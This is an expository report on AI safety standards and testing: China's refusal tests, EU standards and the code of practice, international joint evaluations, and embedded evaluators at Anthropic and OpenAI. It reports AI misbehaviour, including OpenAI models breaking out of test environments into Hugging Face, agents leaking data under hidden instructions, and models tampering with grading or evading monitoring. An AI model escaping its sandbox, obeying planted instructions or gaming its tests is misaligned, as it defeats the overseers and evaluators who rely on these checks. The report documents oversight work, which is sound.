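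The second refusal limit keeps developers from passing by blocking every political topic. The 90 percent mark is looser than it seems, because the bank needs only 50 questions on each political risk. If a bank holds 2,000 questions, about 25 of those 50 will appear in a sample of 1,000, so a service could fail all of them and still score 97.5 percent. Such a service would probably not be approved, because it would also fail the refusal test, and officials question models themselves before approving them.

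A pass rate of this kind suits content that does harm gradually, such as insults or false rumors, but it would be a poor safeguard against weapons. If a model had a 10 percent chance of giving useful help with a nerve agent on each independent attempt, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting that help at least once. After twenty tries, the chance would be about 88 percent.

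None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons or hacking. TC260-003 does advise providers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of models to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it includes no test for these dangers.

### Two meanings of safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, including the security of the state. ISO's general guide to writing safety standards defines harm as injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A chatbot's answer that criticizes the Communist Party does no harm in that sense, but it can fall into the first category of risk in the Chinese standard.

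SC 42's standards use a broader idea of risk than the general guide does, and they overlap with the Chinese list on discrimination, privacy and unreliable information. A company with a good process under ISO/IEC 42001 would have done part of the work for a Chinese registration. Because the standard leaves the criteria open, the company could add political content to them, and China can adopt the standard unchanged while keeping its own rules on political speech.

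Unlike the ISO texts, the Chinese standard sets numerical thresholds that a service must meet before it goes on sale. Another government could adopt the sampling method but use its own list of risks, and so decide for itself what counts as safe.

### China's frameworks for frontier risks

Chinese institutions have dealt with catastrophic risks separately, in non-binding documents. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Both cover AI that helps people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and AI that escapes human control, and the second makes preventing loss of control a guiding principle. They describe risks and countermeasures in general terms and set no test-score thresholds. The framework was one of the sources for China's risk management standard, GB/T 46347-2025.

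In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets two kinds of thresholds, "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. A developer can release a model that stays below the yellow lines and keep monitoring it. If the model crosses a yellow line, the developer should add safeguards and restrict access. If it crosses a red line, the developer should stop development or deployment.

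The laboratory then tested recent models, Chinese and foreign, in seven areas that included hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. None crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, because they were good at changing people's opinions. The researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Those results are from mid-2025, and models have become much more capable since.

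This approach is closer to the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published than to ISO/IEC 42001 or TC260-003. Researchers and companies had made capability thresholds familiar in both countries without any vote in a standards body. Compliance with the Chinese framework is also voluntary, as it is with the company policies. A Chinese developer could ignore the red lines and still register its chatbot, but it could not register a chatbot that failed the refusal test.

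## European standards under the EU AI Act

Companies can ignore ISO/IEC 42001 or the Shanghai laboratory's red lines without breaking the law, but the European Union gives some technical standards more legal weight. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, states duties in general terms, and regulators presume that a company has met them if it follows the relevant standard. Foreign companies have a reason to follow these standards too, because the EU has about 450 million consumers.

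The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps the police, and general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. A European committee writes the standards for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the European Commission, the EU's executive, organized the drafting of a code of practice.

### From a request to a presumption

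Since 1985, EU laws on products such as toys and lifts have stated "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. Article 17 of the AI Act likewise requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, and lists what it must cover but not how. EN 18286, the first standard written for the Act, supplies those details.

1. Request. In May 2023, a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, to write the standards. It did not ask ETSI, the telecom standards organization, where companies hold votes of their own.
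2. Drafting. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21, which they had set up in 2021. National bodies appoint the experts who write the drafts. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers.
3. Enquiry. National bodies collect comments and vote, and large countries' votes weigh more. For EN 18286 they had twelve weeks, from October 30, 2025, to January 22, 2026, according to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a specialist newsletter. A second ballot, the Formal Vote, normally follows.
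4. Assessment. The Commission checks the finished text against the law. Its criteria include whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices.
5. Citation. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on July 12, 2026, and the citation took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

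The standard has legal effect only once it is cited. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows EN 18286 meets the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. A provider can prove compliance another way, but that takes more work and is riskier. For some biometric systems, applying harmonised standards also lets the provider assess its own compliance instead of having to pay an outside assessor.

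A member state or the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation, which limits or ends the presumption of conformity. The EU's top court has held that cited standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public has a right to see them. JTC 21 is therefore writing something close to legislation, so its membership is a political matter.

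### What JTC 21 took from ISO and what it wrote itself

CEN and CENELEC have long-standing agreements with ISO and the IEC to avoid duplicating work, and JTC 21 began with international texts. It adopted ISO/IEC 22989 on terminology, ISO/IEC 23053 on describing machine learning systems, and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, which became a European standard in 2024.

ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it had compared the standard with Article 17 and found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system.

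ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm, and aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a recruitment company's software marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company should consider the effect on those applicants, but it sets its own criteria and could conclude that the expected lawsuits are affordable. Under the AI Act, the applicants' loss counts even if it costs the company nothing.

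BSI (2026), Britain's standards body, made the same comparison in a webinar and found that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality standard, includes the regulatory compliance strategy that Article 17 requires. EN 18286 follows the order of Article 17. It covers how a provider governs, documents and controls a system from design to retirement, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

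ISO/IEC 23894 has been adopted as a European standard. Because China's risk management standard also draws on it, a European company could build one process that serves Chinese assessments and much of the AI Act, as SESEC points out. But following ISO/IEC 23894 does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. JTC 21 is writing its own requirements for that purpose, and in May it sent the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), to national bodies. Other drafts cover logging, datasets, bias and cybersecurity.

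Article 9 of the EU AI Act leaves much of the judgment about acceptable risk to the provider of a high-risk system, which must reduce risks until it judges what remains to be acceptable. Unlike under ISO/IEC 42001, a public authority can disagree, order the system off the market and fine the company.

### Who sits in the committee

National standards bodies appoint experts to JTC 21, and they generally accept people who work for the local subsidiary of a foreign company. An engineer at Microsoft's or Huawei's German office can therefore join through Germany's standards body. Outsiders cannot easily find out how many experts work for foreign companies, because the committee's online platform lists each expert's national body but not their employer, and the code of conduct prohibits participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

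Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to count JTC 21's members and reported in January 2025 that more than half worked for companies or consultancies, with American technology companies well represented. It then complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied by citing a March 2025 survey run by JTC 21's own members, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

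These two majorities may be compatible, because an independent consultant counts as independent in the survey but as a corporate interest in the campaigners' tally. JTC 21 does not require consultants to name their clients, and the complaint asked for that disclosure. The Commission refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude AI developers, whose expertise the committee needs.

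Small businesses, consumers and trade unions have a role in writing the standards, but the groups representing them are short of money. An association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the risk management standard. The European consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year from the EU for all its standards work, not only AI, and ETUC about €366,000.

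The European Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them, but she urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The agendas, minutes and membership list were not public during the inquiry.

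How much influence foreign companies have in JTC 21 is unknown. It is limited because national bodies vote on the standards and the Commission can refuse to cite them. But as at ISO and 3GPP, whoever drafts a clause can shape the text. No public evidence indicates that Chinese companies have steered any of the drafts.

### Late standards and a postponed law

The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025, more than a year before the high-risk duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. JTC 21 missed the date by a wide margin. A dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

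In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to speed up their standards work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the Formal Vote if the enquiry goes well, with comments held over for the next version. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the leadership also asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of already active experts to finish the main drafts. This saves time but disadvantages newcomers and organizations that can't send someone to every meeting.

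The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems classed as high-risk by their use, such as hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the preamble, the reasons included late standards and member states' delays in setting up their authorities. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the standards being ready, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

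The new dates leave little time. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a catalogue entry for the logging standard, gives May 2027 as the planned publication date. The Commission cited EN 18286 three months after its adoption, and at that pace the logging standard would gain legal effect around the end of August 2027, about three months before providers need it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning to write its own "common specifications" as a substitute, though it might do so if the standards proved inadequate.

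JTC 21 ended up influencing when the law applies as well as what compliance means. Each missed deadline benefited anyone who wanted the duties delayed. There is no evidence that anybody slowed the work on purpose, and the task was hard enough to explain the delay, because the committee had to turn phrases about fundamental rights into requirements an engineer can test, which standards committees had rarely attempted.

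### The code of practice for general-purpose models

JTC 21's standards do not cover the most capable models, which have their own chapter in the Act. Providers of these models have had duties since August 2, 2025. Until a harmonised standard for these models exists, providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, though the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, invited nearly a thousand companies, academics, civil society groups and other participants to comment. Thirteen independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The Commission and the member states endorsed it by August 1.

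The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that line. A company that signs the chapter agrees to write a safety framework, apply it to each such model and send the AI Office a report when it releases one. The main steps are:

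- Identify the risks. Every signatory must assess four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must look for others as well.
- Set the thresholds. For each risk the company defines tiers in measurable terms, mostly by what the model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond what its models have reached.
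- Evaluate. The company tests the model with current methods and makes a serious effort to draw out dangerous abilities.
- Bring in outsiders. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified.
- Decide. If the risk is not acceptable under the company's own criteria, it must add safeguards, or hold back or withdraw the model.
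- Report incidents. A serious cybersecurity breach calls for a first report within five days, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

The chapter, like the Shanghai laboratory's framework, resembles the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published. Under the code, as under ISO/IEC 42001, each company sets its own risk thresholds. But the AI Office sees them, can ask for changes, and can fine a company that breaks the underlying law. A regulator can therefore check what a few developers had been doing voluntarily, and a company that loosened its policy would have to explain the change to the office.

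By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. None were Chinese. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

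### What the code means for free Chinese models

The Act applies to a developer anywhere in the world that places a model on the EU market, even if the release is free. Developers who release open-weight models under a genuinely free license are exempt from some administrative requirements, including appointing a representative in the EU. The exemptions end if a model poses systemic risk, and its developer must then meet the same evaluation and incident-reporting requirements as developers of closed models.

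The first question for a Chinese model is therefore whether its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took roughly a third of that by outside estimates. Later models are larger, but developers often don't publish how much computation the training took.

Responsibility for a model seldom passes to its European users. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. A start-up in Lyon that trains Qwen further on French legal documents would use a tiny fraction of that, so the duties for the base model would stay with Alibaba.

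The Act's rules would be difficult to enforce against a developer with no assets or staff in Europe. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but it cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. Italy had this problem in January 2025, when its data protection authority acted against DeepSeek over privacy. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights.

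A free model can also loosen the code for other developers. The chapter requires developers to protect their model weights from theft, but it exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible, since a thief could simply download the better model. But whenever Moonshot or Alibaba releases the weights of a stronger model, the code stops requiring protection for some closed Western models, even if no one has adopted a Chinese rule.

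### The first cases

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a year after providers' duties began. It can demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Within weeks or months, the Commission had used its power to ask questions. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that during cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to break out of their test environments and into Hugging Face, the site where most developers download open models. Anthropic's agents had also reached outside organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office was looking into both companies by mid-October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic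 replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing their replies on December 6. Formal proceedings could open that month, though Faisal writes that the decision may slip into January.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches these events, because it exempts research and testing on a model before its release. The exemption makes more sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory than for one that breaks into another company's servers, and it would not cover a model already on sale. If the exemption applies, the EU's rules would barely apply to the period in which developers first find out what a new model can do.

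Both companies under scrutiny are American, and both signed the safety chapter. They have European customers, offices and revenue, so they can't simply ignore a letter from the EU. The EU has yet to show that it could put the same pressure on a Chinese developer that gives its models away.

### Do European rules spread?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules to other countries the Brussels effect. A company that sells in Europe must meet European rules there, and it will follow them everywhere if making a second version for other countries costs more than it saves. Other governments may then copy the law, sometimes because their exporters already comply and want domestic rivals to bear the same cost.

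According to Bradford, EU rules spread abroad when the market is large, the regulator is competent and strict, customers can't easily move elsewhere, and the product is hard to split into versions. The last condition fits the AI Act's rules for large models better than its rules for uses such as hiring. Developers train a large model once and sell it in most countries, so testing whether it helps people make nerve agents, done for the AI Office, also covers the model sold to customers in Jakarta. The seller of a hiring tool can add human review and logging for customers in Spain and leave both out in Texas.

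Companies do offer different products in different regions when it suits them. Apple held back new AI features from European iPhones in 2024, and Meta's license for some of its open models excluded companies based in the EU. In these cases the European rules, or uncertainty about them, kept a product out of Europe without changing it elsewhere.

Copying of the EU AI Act by governments is easier to see but harder to interpret. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, and requires large foreign providers to name a local representative. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a bill with risk categories like the EU's. But Canada's comparable bill died in January 2025, and Japan passed a law that promotes AI and has no fines.

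For the largest models, the closest counterpart to the EU code is a 2025 California law that requires big developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU may have influenced the law, but the similarity is weak evidence of this, because California's lawmakers could read the same company policies that the code's drafters had read.

The postponement makes the European example less persuasive for high-risk systems. Governments that might copy the law want to see it work first, but until December 2027 they will have no court rulings to study and no companies to consult that have had to comply with the high-risk duties. Businesses outside Europe also have less reason to comply early with rules that have already been delayed once.

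The EU's deregulation of AI has been limited. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The amendment left the duties on general-purpose models in place. In the same month that the EU gave other companies more time to comply, it gained power over the largest developers, because the amendment put the AI Office in sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

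The EU's influence on AI standards extends to countries where the AI Act is not law. CEN's members include the standards bodies of Britain, Switzerland, Turkey and Serbia, and each must publish EN 18286 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Companies there do not have to follow the standard at home, but a Turkish manufacturer that wants to sell a high-risk system in Germany will find it already in Turkey's national catalogue. Turkey and Serbia have also applied to join the EU, and would have to adopt the Act itself before joining.

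## Government institutes that test advanced models

The EU's AI Office also belongs to an international network of government bodies that test advanced models. The network has no legal powers. Its members run joint tests and publish testing advice that outsiders can follow or ignore.

### Ten members and a new name

The United States launched the evaluation network in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

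In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the official reason for the new name, that the science of measurement has to keep pace with the technology. This doesn't explain why the members removed "safety" when they added "measurement".

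Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The American institute became CAISI that June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation. In Washington, "safety" had come to suggest rules for companies and limits on what chatbots may say, so leaving it out of the network's name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore still call their own bodies safety institutes.

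The network has also changed its stated purpose, and now justifies testing mainly as a way to build the trust that governments and businesses need before they adopt AI.

### Three joint tests

The members have published three joint exercises, all of them begun under the old name:

| Exercise | Models tested | Languages | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta | 14, in one of three tests | Math, reading, general knowledge |
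| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | 10 | Refusing harmful requests |
| Mid-2025 | Four unnamed models, at least three of them open-weight | 9, for fraud and leaks | Agents: fraud, leaks of private data, hacking |

In 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers evaluated the same model to see whether their scores would match. On math problems for schoolchildren, the scores at first differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

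British, Singaporean and American institutes got different scores for a model on a reading test, and no bug explained the gap. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. Singapore's added four worked examples and got 77.5. The American institute told the model to reason step by step, spent more time refining the instructions, and got 82.7. None of these scores is wrong, but the British one is closer to what a casual user would see, and the American one is closer to what a determined user could get out of the model.

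Singapore, Japan and Britain led the language exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented in Paris in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The members translated more than 6,000 prompts that asked the two models to help with crimes, break copyright, reveal private information or ignore their instructions. Both models did somewhat worse in languages other than English, and attempts to make them ignore their instructions succeeded most often.

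A third AI model graded the answers, and people then checked its grades. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that they disagreed with the AI grader on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, which the grader accepted. China's refusal test, described earlier, lets a chatbot answer no more than 5 percent of the questions it should refuse, so an AI grader this unreliable in Mandarin could not be used to determine whether a chatbot had passed.

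People also disagreed about what counts as harm. Canada graded the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse.

The exercise on agents was the largest. The testers gave AI agents simulated tools, such as email and banking software, and asked them to commit fraud or exposed them to hidden instructions to leak private data. The two models tested behaved safely in about 46 and 23 percent of tasks on average, much worse than the models in the language exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

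The agents often resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canadian testers found that they were also worse at operating the tools in Farsi, so some of the apparent safety came from incompetence. The testers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes how Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests. Technical faults, such as missing files and failed connections, appeared in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In a test of a dangerous ability, such mistakes make the model look safer than it is.

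The United States co-led the first exercise but is not listed among the participants in the other two. The testers still ran one set of tasks in the hacking tests with code that CAISI, the US institute, had written.

### What the members agreed on

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which Britain's institute set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and choose between measuring a model's best performance and its typical one. Evaluators should also check their results for errors, report each test separately, write the main findings for non-specialists, state the uncertainty, and take account of different languages and cultures.

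Few governments or companies would object to any of this. The open questions were harder, especially whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the ability it measures could cause real-world harm. Some people at the San Diego meeting pointed out that many evaluations measure general performance rather than risk. The other questions were what to test first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete product as well as the model inside it.

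The network's first full guide followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can grade. Its main steps are:

1. Define the purpose. Evaluators decide why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure.
2. Choose the tests. They read the questions, check that strong models don't all score near the top, and consider whether the model may have seen the answers during training.
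3. Design the procedure. It should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use and fit the budget. Every model should face the same grading, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do.
4. Bring out the model's abilities. Evaluators try different prompts and settings on about 70 to 80 percent of the questions. They keep the rest unseen for the score they report, because otherwise they would be tuning the model to its own exam.
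5. Run the test. They start with a small trial and keep complete records, including the model version, the settings and the company hosting the model.
6. Look for errors. They read transcripts and watch for models that find the answers online, tamper with the grading or behave differently because they have noticed the test.

### How one model can get three scores

The guide also covers how evaluators combine repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose an institute gives a model 100 hacking tasks and ten attempts at each. The model always solves 30 of them, never solves 20, and has a one-in-five chance of solving each of the other 50 on any given attempt.

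- Average success. The model earns 30 points for the tasks it always solves and 50 × 0.2 = 10 for the uncertain ones, so it scores 40 percent.
- Solved in most attempts. A task with a one-in-five chance almost never succeeds six times out of ten, so the model scores 30 percent.
- Solved at least once. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The model scores about 30 + 50 × 0.89, or 75 percent.

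If a law banned any model that could solve half the tasks, this one would be legal by two of these measures and illegal by the third. The example is not extreme. In the joint hacking tests, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49 percent of the tasks in one set, and the other model did so for 57 percent.

The right measure depends on the purpose. A hacker who can keep retrying needs only one success, while a bank that uses a model to answer customers cares about the average. The guide lists all three measures and leaves the choice to the evaluator, who should explain it. Scores also vary by chance. According to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89 percent on another set of similar questions. A rival that scores 87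 may therefore be no better.

### What the guide leaves undecided

The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it sets no score at which a model becomes dangerous. It also leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and human uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who have, for example, only a search engine. The nerve agent threshold imagined earlier would need this kind of study. An evaluator can follow the guide to measure a model's knowledge of chemistry very well without learning whether that knowledge would help a poisoner.

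UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) identifies agents as the next priority. Developers increasingly sell models as agents, so the guide already covers only part of what their customers use.

The fullest proposal on thresholds from a member is Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), which starts from the premise that there is no universal pass mark. It suggests that evaluators name failures they would never accept, and otherwise compare the system with its previous version, human performance or similar products. Comparison is practical, but it measures safety against whatever the industry is already doing, so every company's chatbot could get a little worse each year and still pass.

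Publishing everything would not settle these questions, because some tests are dangerous to release. The Canadian post recommends openness by default, but advises withholding questions and answers about weapons, successful methods of breaking safeguards, and enough test questions to keep developers from training on them. The public is therefore least able to check the tests for the most serious dangers.

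### CAISI's draft and American aims

The network's guide draws most heavily on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on automated testing that CAISI published for comment in early 2026. The guide takes its three design principles (comparability, realism and cost control) from the draft and refers readers to it in most parts. Its links lead to the first public draft, so an American proposal had shaped the advice of ten governments within months, while it was still open for comment.

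NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part in the network to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for US interests. In June 2025, Lutnick directed CAISI to help industry develop voluntary standards. American companies would gain if other countries tested models in ways those companies already know, and if governments relied on voluntary standards instead of regulation.

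Washington's stated aim resembles the one that many analysts attribute to Beijing. But little in the guide's advice on keeping records or reporting uncertainty seems distinctively American. The guide also refers to British advice on bringing out a model's abilities, a Singaporean manual, and the EU code of practice's requirement that results be valid and reproducible. American preferences may have had more effect on the choice of subject. For a government that dislikes regulation, a guide to measurement is a better fit than a list of dangerous capabilities. That can't fully explain the choice, because the network includes the European Union, which regulates these models, and the members also lacked agreed methods for the topics they left out.

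### How the guidance could spread without a vote

The guidance may spread furthest through software. Testing software has a network effect, while a shared safety threshold has almost none. UK AISI publishes a free program called Inspect, and Singapore publishes one called Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each comes with many ready-made tests. A new test written for Inspect will run on any model that Inspect can reach, so the program becomes more useful as more people write tests for it. Katz and Shapiro described this indirect network effect for computers and their software. An evaluator who keeps the program's default settings adopts someone else's decisions about attempts and grading, often without noticing.

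Contracts could also make the guide binding. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) passes the guide on to organizations that assess models for governments and businesses. If a ministry wrote the guide into a testing contract, the winning bidder would have to follow it. No member has announced doing this.

The EU code of practice could give the guide some legal weight. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must use current testing methods, and the AI Office, which checks their work, belongs to the network that wrote the guide. A company that followed the guide would have a good argument that its methods were current, although following it would not create a presumption of compliance.

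The network has not announced any plan to submit the guide to SC 42. Singapore could easily connect the network with SC 42, since it ran most of the joint testing and proposed the SC 42 project on testing systems that answer written prompts. Adoption by SC 42 would give the guide more weight under trade rules. The adoption process would also let China and India, which are outside the network, comment and vote on the draft. Governments that like the guide as it is may prefer not to submit it.

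Companies can also take up the network's work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, cites the language exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English. If the developers test in more languages as a result, the exercise will have changed practice without any government requiring it.

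### Who gets to test a closed model

Anyone can pay to query a closed model once it is on sale, and the exercise on agents included one such model. But the developer's safeguards stay on, and the developer can change the model at any time or suspend a customer who keeps trying to make it misbehave. Testing a model before release, or with its safeguards off, normally requires the developer's consent.

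OpenAI has invited outsiders to test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but they get little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the dates that companies and testers had published. UK AISI received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had eight days in April 2026 to test GPT-5.5.

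Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that even a longer test before release would miss much of the danger. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The problem arose long before there was a finished model to test. A company may also use a model internally for months before selling it, and much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors its own systems, which an outside tester cannot see.

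In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The METR team has company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

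METR published its first results under this arrangement in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and to identify which of its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists but have to trust METR's reading of it.

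METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR would be unlikely to publish this if Anthropic could silence it. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, and METR could judge only whether the company's models had met it.

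OpenAI announced a narrower arrangement in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works on an agreed subject and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine the training or monitoring meant to control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

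NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's program as much more restrictive than the access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. OpenAI has also described the program as a way to meet a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

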